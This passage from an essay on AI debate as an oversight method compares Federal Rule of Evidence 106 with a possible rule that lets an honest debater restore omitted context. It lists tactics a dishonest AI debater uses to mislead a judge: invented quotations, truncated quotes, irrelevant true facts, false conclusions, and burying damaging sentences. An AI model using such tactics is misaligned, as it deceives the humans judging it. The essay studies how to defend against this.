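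Bob's objection is useful only if the judge can check it, since Alice could otherwise simply deny it. The objection also makes the check more reliable, because Bob shows the judge where to look. Bob needs only a few words, and the judge needs to read only one study. In the Llama experiment, the judge had to choose which claims to check, although the honest debater knew the text and could have chosen better.

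### Restoring the missing sentence

Courts allow a limited right of reply when a genuine quotation misleads. Capra and Richter (2020) give the example of a defendant who admitted buying the murder weapon but said he had sold it months before the murder. If the prosecutor quotes only the first half, a quote checker would approve the quotation, but jurors will naturally assume that the defendant still owned the gun when the victim died.

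Rule 106 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, known as the rule of completeness, lets the defence insist that the jury hear the rest of a partly quoted statement. The current text, in the House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), also covers any other statement "that in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". Capra and Richter complained that some courts interpreted an older version in a way that left defendants without a remedy. Since December 2023, the rule has allowed a party to complete a statement even if the missing part is hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement that courts don't normally accept as proof.

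Timing matters because a false impression can be hard to undo. The original drafting committee's note, reprinted with the United States Code's *Rule 106* (2012), gives two reasons for the rule. Words taken out of context can mislead, and a correction later in the trial may come too late to repair the damage. Judges can still allow a later correction, according to the 2023 committee note (Carolina Academic Press, 2023).

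The common-law version of the rule also limits what the other side can add. A federal appeals court held in 1982 that the additional passages must be relevant and "throw light upon the parts already admitted", according to Temple Law School's *Rule 106*. The other side therefore can't use the rule to make a speech or a new accusation.

An AI debate could have a similar rule. Software could show the sentences around each quotation, which would reveal that the captain had only *told* the crew he burned the letter. If the captain admits the lie three chapters later, the honest debater would have to ask for that passage. The judge would see both quotations together, and neither side would use up a speech.

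This would give a dishonest debater fewer chances to mislead than a full rebuttal would, but it wouldn't remove them all. A dishonest debater could ask for long passages that bury a damaging sentence, so someone would have to decide what counts as necessary context. The honest debater would also have to notice what was missing, which the debaters in Khan and colleagues' study often failed to do.

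### When a check can replace a rebuttal

A check can replace a rebuttal if it settles the disputed point, the checker is reliable and the judge accepts the result. In other cases, the honest side still has something to explain:

| What happens in the debate | What the check can establish | What the honest side still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The liar invents a quotation | The words aren't in the source | Nothing, if the judge heeds the result |
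| The liar says a program works on every input | It fails on a particular input | Suggest the input |
| The liar cuts a quotation short | The quoted words are genuine | Supply the missing words |
| The liar states an irrelevant fact | The fact is true | Explain why it doesn't matter |
| The liar draws a false conclusion from true facts | The facts are true | Show where the reasoning fails |
| The checker wrongly rejects an honest claim | Nothing reliable | Point out the checker's mistake |

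The checks should therefore come before the final speeches, so that the honest side can correct a faulty result or explain a misleading one. But the dishonest side could use its speech to dispute a correct result, so this order may not always help. Researchers could test it by continuing the 318 Llama debates after the judge's checks, with one short speech from each side only about the results.
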